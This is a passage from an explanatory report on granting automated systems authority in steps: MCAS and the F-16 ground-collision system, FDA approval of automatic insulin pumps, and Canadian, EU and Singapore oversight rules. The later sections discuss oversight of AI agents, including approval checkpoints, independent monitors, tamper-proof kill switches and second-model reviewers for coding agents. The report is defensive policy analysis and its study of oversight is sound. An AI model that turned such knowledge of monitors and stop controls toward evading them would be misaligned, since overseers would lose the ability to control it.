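Needless interventions are a further problem. A car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind, and a safe but slow backup may make the machine useless if it takes over often. An earlier design, Neural Simplex, reduces unnecessary switches by letting the safe controller send some information to the learned one. This is less risky than the reverse, because the safe controller does not come to depend on the learned one. *Synergistic Simplex* proposes that the learned and safe parts cooperate more closely in perception. This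 could reduce false alarms further, but engineers would have to make sure that errors in the learned part can't switch off the protection.

Needless interventions can also cause deaths indirectly. Suppose a sensitive system would prevent 98% of ground collisions, but annoys pilots so much that they switch it off for half of their risky flying. It then prevents only 49%, far fewer than a less sensitive system that prevents 90% and stays on all the time. The F-16 engineers' decision to prioritize avoiding interference over preventing collisions may therefore have prevented more collisions.

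### Why one system was so much safer

The table compares the original MCAS with the F-16 system.

| | Original MCAS | F-16 system |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A high reading from one angle sensor | A predicted recovery path that comes too close to mapped terrain |
| What it does | Pushes the nose down | Rolls upright and pulls up |
| How it ends | After each movement, but the pilot's trimming resets it | When the aircraft is clear of the ground |
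| Likely result of a false alarm soon after take-off | The aircraft heads towards the ground | The aircraft climbs |
| How the pilot stops it | Trim switches for a few seconds, or cutout switches | An override |

The most important difference between the two systems is probably the effect of a false alarm. It is reasonable to let a machine stop a reactor or freeze a bank card by itself because a mistaken stop usually does little harm. A mistaken pull-up in an F-16 is usually harmless too, although it could be dangerous in close formation or with another aircraft above. A mistaken push towards the ground shortly after take-off is about as dangerous as the stall it is meant to prevent. The case for letting a machine do this alone is much weaker, and the evidence that the danger is real has to be much better, yet MCAS acted on one reading from one sensor.

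The F-16 system also checks the aircraft's situation before it acts, including how much room is left. The original MCAS did not check how close the ground was or whether the pilots could still regain control after another stabilizer movement. Boeing's new cap on total movement partly fixes this by making the software stop while the pilots, who are the backup, can still fly the aircraft with the column. This is the safety condition from runtime assurance, except that here it limits the automatic system to protect the pilots' ability to recover.

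The ability to override a system is less useful if the pilot does not know the system exists. F-16 pilots know what Auto GCAS does and when to expect it. The Lion Air crew could have stopped MCAS with two switches, but first they had to work out, among several false warnings, that the stabilizer was the problem. The F-16 system also takes over mostly when the pilot has stopped responding, whereas MCAS acted against pilots who were awake and opposing it. Steady opposition from a conscious pilot is some evidence that an automatic system may be wrong, and the original MCAS did not use that evidence.

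The comparison is not entirely fair to Boeing. A fighter pilot has an ejection seat and accepts risks that airline passengers don't, and the F-16 system had only one purpose. MCAS began as a minor correction to the feel of the controls, and few people would have asked for that version to be tested as thoroughly as a collision avoidance system. Such testing was warranted once Boeing raised the limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but Boeing relied on its assessment of the 0.6-degree version when it gave MCAS the additional authority.

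## Insulin pumps that were given authority one step at a time

Automatic insulin pumps were given authority more carefully than MCAS was. Each time a maker wanted its pump to do more by itself, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, asked for clinical evidence on the new version. Insulin can kill, but within about ten years pumps went from sounding an alarm to calculating and giving many of the doses.

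Insulin pumps are mainly for people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies no longer make insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. They need a small background flow of insulin all day, plus larger doses when they eat or when their glucose is too high. A pump delivers both through a thin tube under the skin. A separate sensor on the body estimates glucose every few minutes. The usual target range is 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

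Too much insulin can kill within hours. According to *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes*, low glucose that lasts two to four hours may lead to seizures, and the body's defences against it are weaker at night. Too little insulin usually damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years. But a person with almost no insulin can develop diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening buildup of acids in the blood. This can start within hours of a pump failure, because pump users have no long-acting insulin in reserve. A pump can therefore stop safely for a while, but it can't stay off the way a reactor can.

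### From alarms to automatic doses

The table shows how the devices' authority grew in the United States.

| Year and device | What the device could do alone | What stayed with the user |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2013 | Sound an alarm | All changes to insulin |
| 2013, MiniMed 530G | Stop insulin for up to two hours | All doses |
| 2016, MiniMed 670G | Also raise and lower background insulin | Entering meals, calibrating the sensor, accepting correction doses |
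| 2019, Control-IQ | Also give correction doses when glucose is high | Entering meals |
| 2023, iLet | Also work out meal doses from a rough description | Indicating whether a meal is usual, larger or smaller |

The first step was to let the pump take a protective action. The 530G sounded an alarm when glucose fell to a preset level between 60 and 90 mg/dL, and stopped the insulin if the user did not respond (Healio, *FDA approves first artificial pancreas system with threshold suspension*, 2013). This is the sixth level on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the machine acts unless the user objects. This level suits the task because a user who doesn't respond may be unconscious. The FDA approved the 530G only for people aged 16 and over.

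The 670G could give more insulin as well as less. It was the first device the FDA approved to adjust background insulin automatically, for people aged 14 and over. Users still had to enter the carbohydrate in their meals and accept any correction dose, according to MD+DI's *Diabetes Device a Step Closer to Artificial Pancreas* (2016).

The order makes sense because each new kind of action was harder to undo. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers someone's glucose by 45 mg/dL, and the pump's background rate is 0.8 units an hour. If the controller wrongly doubles that rate for an hour, it lowers glucose by an extra 36 mg/dL, and stopping the pump for the next hour makes up for it. A mistaken correction dose of three units lowers glucose by 135 mg/dL. Because the pump can't remove insulin, it would have to stop for nearly four hours to compensate, and the user would need to eat sugar long before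 then.

### The trial of automatic stopping

Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues (2013) tested the stopping feature in the ASPIRE In-Home trial, reported in *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia*. Medtronic, the feature's maker, funded the trial. They enrolled 247 people who had at least two night-time lows during a two-week preliminary period. For three months, 121 used a pump that could stop by itself at night, and 126 used a similar pump that could not.

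People with the stopping feature had 1.5 night-time lows a week, compared with 2.2 in the control group. A measure combining the depth and duration of each low was 37.5% lower. Their HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over about three months, was nearly the same as the control group's, so the feature did not noticeably raise their overall glucose.

Four people had a severe low, meaning a coma, a seizure or a need for medical help, all of them in the control group. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because all four would fall in the control group about 7% of the time even if the feature made no difference.

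The trial also measured how high glucose rose after the pump stopped insulin. At the end of 1,438 night-time stops that lasted the full two hours, glucose averaged 93 mg/dL. Two hours after the insulin restarted, it averaged 169, and it was above 200 in about a quarter of cases. Nobody developed ketoacidosis. So a needless two-hour stop is usually a minor problem, which is the main argument for letting the pump stop insulin without permission.

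Insulin already in the body kept working during a stop, so glucose was still below 70 after a third of these two-hour stops. The pump restarted anyway. In most industrial systems a person should approve a restart, but a sleeping patient can't, and a pump that waited for approval could cause ketoacidosis.

### The trial of automatic dosing

The 2019 step had a larger and longer trial than the 2016 one. Brown, Kovatchev and Beck (2019) led the iDCL trial of Control-IQ, with 168 participants aged 14 to 71 at seven American university centres. For six months, 112 used Control-IQ and 56 used a glucose sensor and a pump without automatic control. All 168 completed the trial.

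| Result | Control-IQ | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Time in target range, before the trial | 61% | 59% |
| Time in target range, during the trial | 71% | 59% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL, during the trial | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Severe lows | 0 | 0 |
| Cases of ketoacidosis | 1 | 0 |

After adjustment for differences between the groups, Control-IQ users spent 2.6 more hours a day in the target range than the control group. The benefit was greatest towards morning, when the controller aims for a lower glucose level and the user is usually asleep. Users' HbA1c also fell by a third of a percentage point more. This result is useful because HbA1c is measured in a laboratory, whereas time in range is measured by the same kind of sensor that guides the controller. Later trials of other systems had fairly similar results. *Glycaemic control and variability with different commercially available hybrid closed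 loop systems* pooled 37 trials of seven systems and found an average time in range of 70.8% in adults.

The 112 users had no severe lows, but their combined use came to only about 56 years. The true rate could still be as high as one severe low per 19 years of use, or more than 50,000 a year among a million users. The FDA can therefore require makers to keep collecting data on rare harms after a controller goes on sale.

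The control group's pumps could not stop insulin automatically, so the trial did not show how much automatic dosing adds to the 2013 feature. The 2016 change, from stopping insulin to giving more of it, had weaker support than the safer change before it. The FDA approved the 670G on the basis of a trial with 124 patients, according to the Star Tribune's *Medtronic gets FDA approval for automated insulin delivery device* (2016). Three years later, Brown and colleagues wrote that the device still needed randomised trials.

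A software error discovered in Control-IQ in March 2019 in some circumstances stopped insulin for up to several hours, or caused a wrong dose when delivery restarted. The trial paused automatic control as a precaution, and 33 people ran their pumps themselves for up to four weeks until they received an update. Nobody was seriously harmed. The pause was easy because users still knew how to manage without the controller, which may be less true of people who have relied on one for ten years.

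### Three parts with separate approvals

The FDA approved the 2013 and 2016 devices as complete systems, through its strictest procedure. Between 2018 and 2019 it created separate categories for the glucose sensor, the dosing controller and the pump, so a company could seek authorisation for one part and combine it with other companies' parts. All three categories are in class II, which is less strict than class III, the legal default for new devices. A dosing controller that meets detailed conditions can therefore reach the market by an easier route than the 2013 pump, which could only stop insulin delivery.

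| Part | What its maker must show | What must happen when data or communication fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Its readings are accurate enough | Gaps in the data must not be large enough to defeat the devices that depend on it |
| Controller | It doses well in the people who will use it | Treatment stays safe, and the controller records what happened |
| Pump | It delivers the right amount and detects blockages in time | Treatment stays safe, for example at a preprogrammed rate |

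The FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) sets accuracy limits for the glucose sensor. More than 85% of readings below 70 mg/dL must be within 15 mg/dL of a laboratory measurement. For readings between 70 and 180 mg/dL, more than 70% must be within 15% of the laboratory measurement, and more than 99% within 40%. The sensor may not read above 180 mg/dL when the true value is below 70, or below 70 when the true value is above 180. The manufacturer must show with 95% confidence that the sensor meets the required percentages.

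The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) requires clinical data for controllers and normally allows them to connect only to sensors and pumps from the other two categories. The controller's maker must also agree with the makers of those parts on who will handle complaints and investigate accidents. Without this agreement and a shared record of events, each company could blame another's part.

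The FDA's *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022) requires the pump to keep operating safely if it receives data outside the specified limits, which gives some protection against a faulty controller. But a dose within those limits can still be wrong for the patient at that moment, and the pump cannot detect this.

Lost connections are fairly common. Users in the iDCL trial reported 137 device problems, about one for every five months of use, and connectivity problems were the most frequent. When the Omnipod 5 controller has received no sensor data for 20 minutes, it gives no more than the preprogrammed background insulin, according to a summary on the website of Innolitics, a medical software firm. This is a compromise. Someone whose glucose is already falling would be better off if the pump stopped completely, because even the background rate is too much,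 but nearly everyone else would be worse off.

### One sensor for the controller and the alarm

Dividing the device into three parts separates the makers' responsibilities, but it doesn't fully separate monitoring from action. The controller uses the glucose sensor to set the dose, and the low-glucose alarm generally uses the same sensor. Control-IQ has a dedicated safety module to prevent low glucose, but it depends on the same sensor too.

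Suppose someone's glucose is 60 mg/dL and the sensor reads 150. The controller keeps giving insulin, the pump does not stop and the alarm stays silent. This is a common-cause failure, because all three depend on the same sensor. The FDA's accuracy rule prohibits a reading above 180 in this case, but only requires readings like 150 to be rare. The rule's percentages also combine readings from many sensors. If 1% of readings are badly wrong, every sensor could have brief errors, which do little harm, or one sensor in a hundred could be wrong all the time.

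During one of the four severe lows in the control group of ASPIRE In-Home, the sensor never read below 76 mg/dL. Nearly all the pumps with the automatic-stop feature were set to stop at 70, and a pump with that setting would have kept delivering insulin.

In September 2024, the FDA announced a recall of certain FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors that could give falsely high readings. The American College of Physicians (2024) reported two injuries and noted the risk of severe low glucose. In an automatic system, falsely high readings are more dangerous than falsely low ones because the same error can raise the insulin dose and keep the low-glucose alarm from sounding.

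The opposite fault, falsely low readings, was associated with far more harm. In late 2025, the FDA warned that some Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors had this fault. By 14 November, Abbott, the maker, had reported 736 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with it. The warning covered about 3 million sensors in the United States, though all the deaths occurred elsewhere, according to *FDA flags Abbott glucose sensors after deaths, injuries* in Becker's Hospital Review. The two totals don't show which direction is more dangerous, because the number of faulty sensors and the completeness of reporting may have differed greatly between the two faults.

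The FDA attributed the harm to decisions people made because they believed the readings, such as eating too much carbohydrate or skipping insulin. It did not attribute the deaths to automatic pumps. But its notice, reproduced in the Alabama Board of Medical Examiners' *FDA ALERT*, includes instructions for people who use the sensors with connected insulin devices. In such a system, a falsely low reading can make the controller withhold insulin while the alarm prompts the user to eat. Both responses raise glucose, and the high-glucose alarm may not sound. A protective action that is harmless for two hours could become dangerous if a bad sensor kept triggering it for days.

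A finger-prick blood test is a much more independent check because it uses a different device and a different sample. People in ASPIRE In-Home did about six a day, partly to calibrate their sensors, while Control-IQ users in the iDCL trial typically did one every five days. Sensors had improved a great deal by then, and few patients would want to go back to six a day, but the most independent check nearly disappeared while the controller's authority was growing. Testing whenever symptoms and readings disagree would restore some of the protection, but only if the user is awake and notices the symptoms.

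The sensor monitors the pump better than it monitors the controller. If the tube comes loose, the pump may keep recording doses that never reach the body, but the sensor will show rising glucose. Tube and needle failures caused the one case of ketoacidosis in the iDCL trial and almost all the milder episodes of high glucose that patients reported. The sensor can detect such failures, but a person has to replace the part.

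An accurate sensor is also of little use if nobody hears its alarm. In a safety notice, the FDA (2025) described reports of people who did not receive or hear alerts from their phones, and advised users to check their settings after changing their phone or its software.

### Systems that need no meal announcements

As of October 2026, commercial systems still relied on users to announce meals and exercise, according to Isaacs (2026) in *Diabetes Dialogue*. Meals are difficult because food can raise glucose faster than injected insulin lowers it. A controller that waits for glucose to rise will dose late, and if it then gives a large dose to catch up, the insulin may still be lowering glucose after the meal's effect has passed.

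Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, described a first trial of Medtronic's MiniMed Vivera controller, in which 24 adults used it in three ways, for three weeks each. They spent 82.3% of the time in the target range when they announced every meal, 76.7% when they announced meals as they liked and 73.8% when they announced none. They were in range for about two hours a day less with no announcements than with every meal announced. Time below 54 mg/dL stayed at 0.2–0.3%, or three to four minutes a day.

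These are good results for a system that receives no information about meals, but the participants already had well-controlled diabetes. People who often forget to announce meals might gain more from such a system, but nobody has yet tested this controller in people with poorer control.

Breakthrough T1D, the American diabetes charity formerly called JDRF, published a framework in October 2026 for deciding when a system counts as fully automatic. The system must work without requiring users to announce meals or activity, and must keep glucose below 54 mg/dL for less than 1% of the time. The framework has three classes, based on how much of the time glucose is between 70 and 140 mg/dL, a narrower range than the usual target. The lowest class requires more than 50%, the middle class more than 70% and the top class more than 90%. To earn an additional grade within the top class, a system must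 handle 30 minutes of moderate exercise with no time below 54 mg/dL.

The framework grades results, so it avoids some of the problems of automation levels that describe only what the machine does. Trials must also include representative patients and measure quality of life, which makes it harder for a system to qualify by being tested only on enthusiasts who eat low-carbohydrate diets. Isaacs reports that neural-network controllers have reached phase 3 trials, though it is uncertain how quickly they adapt to day-to-day changes in a person's activity.

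Graduated autonomy allows more automation where the risk is lower, so fully automatic dosing may be easier to justify in type 2 diabetes, in which most people still make some insulin and severe lows are generally less common. *Fully automated closed-loop insulin delivery in adults with type 2 diabetes* reports a trial with 26 participants, in which time in range was 66.3% with automatic delivery and 32.3% with standard insulin treatment.

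### What the wait cost patients

Medtronic had sold a pump with the stopping feature outside the United States since 2009, four years before American approval (JDRF, 2013). The company filed the last part of its US application only in June 2012 (Medtronic, 2012), and the FDA then took nearly 16 months to approve it. The FDA's review therefore explains only part of the delay, though its demands for evidence may also have affected how soon Medtronic could apply.

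The ASPIRE trial gives a rough idea of the harm from delay. Its control group had severe lows at a rate of 0.13 per person per year. If the feature would have prevented all of them, each year of delay meant about 130 severe lows for every 1,000 similar patients. That estimate is probably too high, since it rests on four events and assumes the feature works perfectly, and it applies only to people prone to lows. But even a quarter as many would be substantial harm to accept for more certainty about an action that earlier, smaller studies had already suggested was fairly safe.

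Granting authority in steps does not have to be slow. The FDA approved the 670G, which doses insulin automatically, about three months after Medtronic applied. That review was quicker than the one for the stopping feature, even though the case for waiting was stronger with automatic doses, because they can cause the low blood sugar that the stopping feature prevents.

Some patients wrote their own control software, shared it for free and connected it to commercial pumps and sensors, in some cases before the FDA had approved any automatic dosing. In 2019 the FDA warned that unauthorised devices could give inaccurate readings or unsafe doses. Health Data Management's *FDA issues warning about use of diabetes management devices* reported that an unauthorised system had caused an insulin overdose that required medical treatment.

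The trial evidence is more favourable than that case suggests. In a randomised trial from New Zealand, published by Burnside and colleagues in 2022, 44 of 97 children and adults used an open-source system for 24 weeks. Their time in range rose from 61% to 71%, while the control group's fell from 58% to 55%. Neither group had a severe low or a case of ketoacidosis. The improvement was about the same as Control-IQ's. However, the trial tested one version of the software with professional support, and 44 people over 24 weeks amount to only about 20 years of use. The trial shows that patients could build a good controller, but it does not establish that every home-built system was safe.

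The two routes converged in 2023, when the FDA cleared a version of Loop, one of the programs that patients had developed. The twiist pump system uses that version. In October 2026, after a 13-week trial with 307 participants, the FDA extended the system's clearance to adults with type 2 diabetes. Bellini reports that participants' time in range rose from 57% to 73%, with no severe lows.

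## Laws and policies that tie human involvement to risk

The FDA judged each new insulin pump on trials of that pump, but governments seldom ask for a trial before an office automates its decisions about benefits, visas or taxes. They more often require a person to take part in those decisions, and some require more human involvement as the risk rises.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a machine makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) lists comparable default bans in Argentina, Kenya, Mauritius and South Africa. Brazil and Québec allow such decisions but require protections for the people affected. These laws apply only to "solely" automated decisions, so an office may be able to escape them by having an official approve whatever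 the machine recommends. European regulators do not accept token approval, but an outsider can rarely tell how much thought an official gave to a case.

### How Canada scores a system

Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making closes that gap by also covering systems that only help officials decide. It applies to any system that makes or supports a decision affecting someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The directive has been binding on new systems in most federal departments since April 2020. The government last amended it on 24 June 2025, according to its page *Progress on AI in government*. Departments had until 24 June 2026 to bring existing systems into line, as *SCITUS* (2026) notes.

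Before a department starts using a system, it must fill in a questionnaire and publish the result. The current version, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points.

| Area | Maximum points | Examples of what the questions cover |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | Reasons for automating, vulnerable clients |
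| System | 17 | What it can do, who built it |
| Algorithm | 15 | Whether it can explain its results, whether it keeps learning |
| Decision | 8 | The kind of decision |
| Impact | 52 | Rights, health, money, how long effects last, whether anyone can reverse them |
| Data | 55 | Personal information, security classification, bias |

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover safeguards such as audit trails and appeals. If the department scores at least 80% on them, it deducts 15% from the risk score. The result, as a percentage of 169, gives the impact level. Level I goes up to 25%, Level II to 50%, Level III to 75%, and Level IV covers anything higher.

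Suppose a system scores 90 points for risk, or 53% of the maximum. This puts it at Level III, where a person must make the final decision. If the department also scores 62 points for safeguards, the deduction lowers the risk score to 76.5 points, or 45%. The system drops to Level II and no longer needs a person to make the final decision. The deduction has this effect for risk scores from about 86 to 99. Giving credit for safeguards is reasonable, but consulting people accounts for only 10 of the 77 safeguard points, so a department can earn the deduction without consulting anyone.

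Adding up points also lets low scores in some areas offset a high score in another. Impact and decision are together worth 60 points, so a system with the worst possible answers in both areas and no points elsewhere would score 36%, which is Level II. A system that can do so much harm probably also handles personal data, which would add points. But the scoring does not guarantee that any irreversible decision will be made by a person. The TrustX rule avoids this problem by putting an AI agent in the highest tier if it has a single top score.

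### What each level requires

The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* describes the effects of Level I decisions as often reversible and brief, and those of Level IV as often irreversible and perpetual. The table shows how duties increase from Level I to Level IV, based on the draft 2025 amendments in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024).

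| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision | The system may make it | The system may make it | A person | A person |
| Outside experts who review the system before launch | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
| Explanation | General, published | Also individual, for refusals | Also individual, for refusals | Also individual, for refusals |
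| Who approves the system | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Head of the department | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

At the two lower levels, people still check the system's quality and can override it. Whatever the level, departments must test the data and the model for accuracy and bias before launch, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains.

One published example is a machine-learning system for managing the employment insurance workload. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives it 30 points for risk and 29 for safeguards. Its final score is also 30, so the safeguards did not qualify for the deduction. The system is at Level I, so 30 points was no more than about 25% of the maximum on the version of the questionnaire then in use. At that level, it did not need outside review, notice to clients, or a person to make the final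 decision.

A department can keep people more involved than its level requires. In *CIMM* (2023), its reply to a parliamentary question, the immigration department listed seven published assessments, one of which gives a Level II rating to software that sorts visitor visa applications from abroad. According to the Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department*, the software approves the eligibility of routine applications by itself, and an officer then decides whether the applicant is admissible and makes the final decision. This division seems sensible because the officer has a chance to stop a mistaken approval.

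Even when an officer decides every case, software that sets the order of the queue affects how long people wait. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the department's assessment with applicants' discussions on Reddit and argues that the assessment does not adequately capture the harm of delay and uncertainty.

There seems to be no published figure for how many federal systems comply with the directive. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyses the government's first register of AI systems, released in November 2025. The register lists 409 systems in 42 departments and agencies, and 86% of them serve internal users. Many of these probably don't need an assessment, but the fields listed in the paper don't include an impact level, so an outsider can't use them to count the missing assessments. The government assembled the register partly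 from access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions, which suggests that it had no complete list.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines a class of high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, lending, public benefits and border control. Article 14 requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, in proportion to each system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. This is more flexible than a points-based questionnaire, but makers must judge what is proportionate, and a regulator may later disagree.

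Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, reverse or ignore its output, and stop it. It does not generally require them to approve each decision. It also expects them to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness is a weak remedy given the evidence that even experts are prone to this bias.

The strictest rule concerns systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. A close lookalike or a blurred photograph can mislead both people, so the second check adds less protection than it might seem. EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities from the rule where it would be disproportionate, although their mistakes can be among the most serious.

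Article 14 was due to take effect in August 2026, but amendments that year postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts.

### Proposals for AI agents

The Canadian and European rules mostly concern systems with a fixed purpose. An AI agent may choose its own steps, so a risk rating for the whole system gives little information about the risk of any one action. Recent proposals therefore tie approval to individual actions.

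In May 2026, researchers, AI companies and government institutes met in Singapore to discuss AI safety. A follow-up report on agents in July recommends human decisions at defined points, depending on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. A person might approve some actions beforehand, watch others as they happen and check the rest in batches. If an agent proves reliable, its users can relax the approval requirements. Developers have to build agents that can pause and ask, and the organisations that deploy them choose which checks to use.

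The report does not specify how much evidence of reliability is enough. Even showing that the error rate is below one in 100 takes about 300 error-free trials, and an update to the underlying model could make those trials irrelevant. A sensible organisation would restart at least part of the count after a major update, but this would be expensive if updates arrived every few weeks.

Under the voluntary framework for agentic AI from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, deployers should set checkpoints for human approval, triggered by high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the agent, or user-set limits. The trigger for unusual behaviour is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone having classified the action correctly in advance, but it does require a way to recognise such behaviour.

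*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines levels of autonomy by the user's role. It treats autonomy as a design choice separate from ability, so a developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step.

| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the research, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | They share the work, and the user can take over at any time |
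| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice; the user can pause it and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone but needs approval for some steps |
| 5 | Observer | The agent works alone while the user watches |

These levels describe how an agent works, not how much autonomy it should have for a given task, though Feng and colleagues suggest the first level for high-stakes expert work. They also propose that an independent body issue autonomy certificates describing how a given agent behaves, for use by other developers and agents. Buyers who assumed that the user was a person could trust a certificate too much, because the user in this scheme can be another AI agent. An agent at the fourth level might therefore get all its approvals from software.

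### One task under five sets of rules

Suppose an agent at a benefits office finds that a claimant's reported earnings don't match an employer's records. It calculates that the office has overpaid the claimant and stops the payments. The table shows who would have to be involved before the agent stopped them.

| Rules | Human involvement before payments stop |
|---|---|
| Canadian directive | None at Level I or II; an official decides at Level III or IV |
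| Article 14 | Not necessarily any, but someone must be able to intervene and reverse the result |
| Report from the Singapore meeting | An official's approval at first, perhaps only checks on batches later |
| Singapore's framework | An official's approval, if the office treats this as a high-stakes decision |
| Levels from Feng and colleagues | An official acts at level 1, may have to approve at level 4 and only watches at level 5 |

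In Europe, the GDPR might require a person's involvement even where Article 14 does not. If an agent wrongly stops a claimant's payments, the claimant may miss a month's rent and lose a home before officials restart the payments. The office might still see the stop as protective, like a bank freezing a card, because it limits the loss of public money and officials can reverse it. Whether an action leads to a safe state depends on whose safety is at stake, and the office that sets the rules does not bear most of the harm from a needless stop.

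### Green's case against relying on human oversight

All these rules assume that a person who can intervene will do so when necessary. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green examined 41 policies and argued that this assumption is mostly wrong. People tend to follow bad advice from a machine, and they often override good advice. Requiring an official to exercise discretion, or to take part in a "meaningful" way, doesn't enable the official to spot the machine's errors.

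Green's second argument is that a promise of human oversight makes it easier for a government to adopt an algorithm that isn't good enough to use. An agency can answer complaints about biased software by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. If a decision turns out badly, that official is also easy to blame, even though someone more senior chose the software.

He would make oversight by institutions the main safeguard, in place of human oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. It could go ahead only after the public or its representatives had reviewed and approved its case. This resembles the FDA's approach to insulin pumps.

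European regulators have tried to improve human oversight instead. The European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS (2025), counts oversight as meaningful only if a person's active involvement improves the quality of decisions. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) is written for EU institutions, and DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a law firm's commentary, recommends it to companies preparing for the AI Act. Verfassungsblog (2025), a site on constitutional law, raises the question of whether a person's mere presence makes a decision accountable or is largely symbolic. Levitina, in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that regulators need to keep assessing whether human control works, because poor oversight can leave people worse off.

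That assessment is feasible. If a system gets 1% of 10,000 decisions wrong and officials override it five times, they have caught at most five of its 100 mistakes. To estimate the error rate, the office can have other officials decide a random sample of cases without seeing the system's answers. Canada's draft 2025 amendments would require departments to record overrides and complaints, which would provide part of the necessary data, and to use those records to correct problems.

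Measurement would meet Green's first objection if it showed that officials catch enough errors. It would meet the second only if somebody with the power to withdraw a failed system would do so. Under his own proposal, getting public approval for every minor algorithm would take a lot of time, and the delay can do harm because officials working without software also make mistakes. His approach is most persuasive for decisions that are hard to reverse, where Canada currently relies on an official's final decision. Even there, a person may be useful for reasons other than accuracy. For example, a claimant can explain to an official why an unusual payment appeared in the records, even if the system has no field for the explanation.

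### Scores from people who want the system

A department that wants to use a system fills in the Canadian questionnaire itself, and a low score saves it work. The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option if they don't know an answer, so a system appears safer when the team knows less about it. Suppose a system should score 48 points, or 28%, which is Level II. If the team can't answer questions worth eight of those points, the score falls to 40, or 24%, which is Level I.

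The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* explains that outside experts review only systems at Level II or above. The 2024 draft would improve the review by having them examine the questionnaire as well as the system. But a department that wrongly scores its system below Level II avoids the review that might have found the mistake. Journalists and researchers can check the published answers, but they can't easily check facts that only the department knows.

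British regulators dealt with this problem for the EPR by grading the control systems themselves. Canada could similarly have outside experts rescore a random sample of Level I systems. It could also treat unknown answers as high-risk until the department finds the answer.

### Small steps with a large result

A threshold for each action can miss harm that builds up over several steps. Before it stops the payments, the benefits agent has to find the employer's records, match them to the claimant, assign the pay to the right weeks and calculate the overpayment. These four steps seem harmless because they only read or process information. But if each of the five steps, including stopping the payments, goes wrong 2% of the time and nothing catches the errors, nearly 10% of the results are wrong.

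Requiring approval for the final step offers limited protection, because the official sees a neat summary that rests on the earlier steps and may approve it without opening the employer's records. To catch a mismatched name, the official would have to repeat part of the agent's work. Relatedly, OpenAI told American standards officials that an incident can result from the order and combination of an agent's actions.

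The Canadian directive partly avoids the problem by rating a whole system according to the decision it supports. But separate systems can still affect the same decision. Since 2018, Canadian immigration officers have used Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that condenses visa applications. The department maintains that Chinook isn't AI and makes no decisions, while immigration lawyers worry that some officers rely on the condensed version and reuse standard reasons for refusal. An officer may take a file from a queue that one tool has sorted and read it in a form that another has shortened. Rating each tool separately would not show how much of the application the officer considered. An assessment that followed a few applications from submission to decision would show this better.

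### Which rules require a separate monitor

The binding rules require little separation between monitoring and action. In Canada, the senior official responsible for a program must complete the assessment, meet the requirements and monitor the results. Outside reviewers are more independent, but the directive requires their review only before launch. The draft amendments also assigned the Treasury Board Secretariat to monitor how departments carry out the policy. This would add some independence at the organisational level, but the Secretariat would not monitor individual decisions.

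Article 14 requires a way to stop a high-risk system, but it does not require a separate monitor to detect when to stop it. Its two-person rule requires two people to confirm separately, though both may rely on the same photograph and software. Feng and colleagues propose certificates issued by a body independent of the developer, but that body would not monitor the agent while it works.

The guidance from Singapore is much firmer. The report from the 2026 meeting calls for stop controls that the agent can't tamper with and continuous monitoring that runs independently of the agent and doesn't rely on the agent's account of its actions. In a case study of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, Singapore's authority similarly advised deployers to run the kill switch on a separate control system. Both documents are voluntary, so whether an agent has a separate monitor still depends largely on the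 companies that build and deploy it.

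## AI coding agents: permission tiers and a second model as reviewer

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer a separate monitor with their coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to work on software. If a programmer asks why a web page loads slowly, the agent reads the code, runs commands on the programmer's computer, looks at the results, and edits and tests files. This sometimes takes hours. Its commands can do nearly anything the programmer could do by hand, including deleting files, publishing private code and changing a live database.

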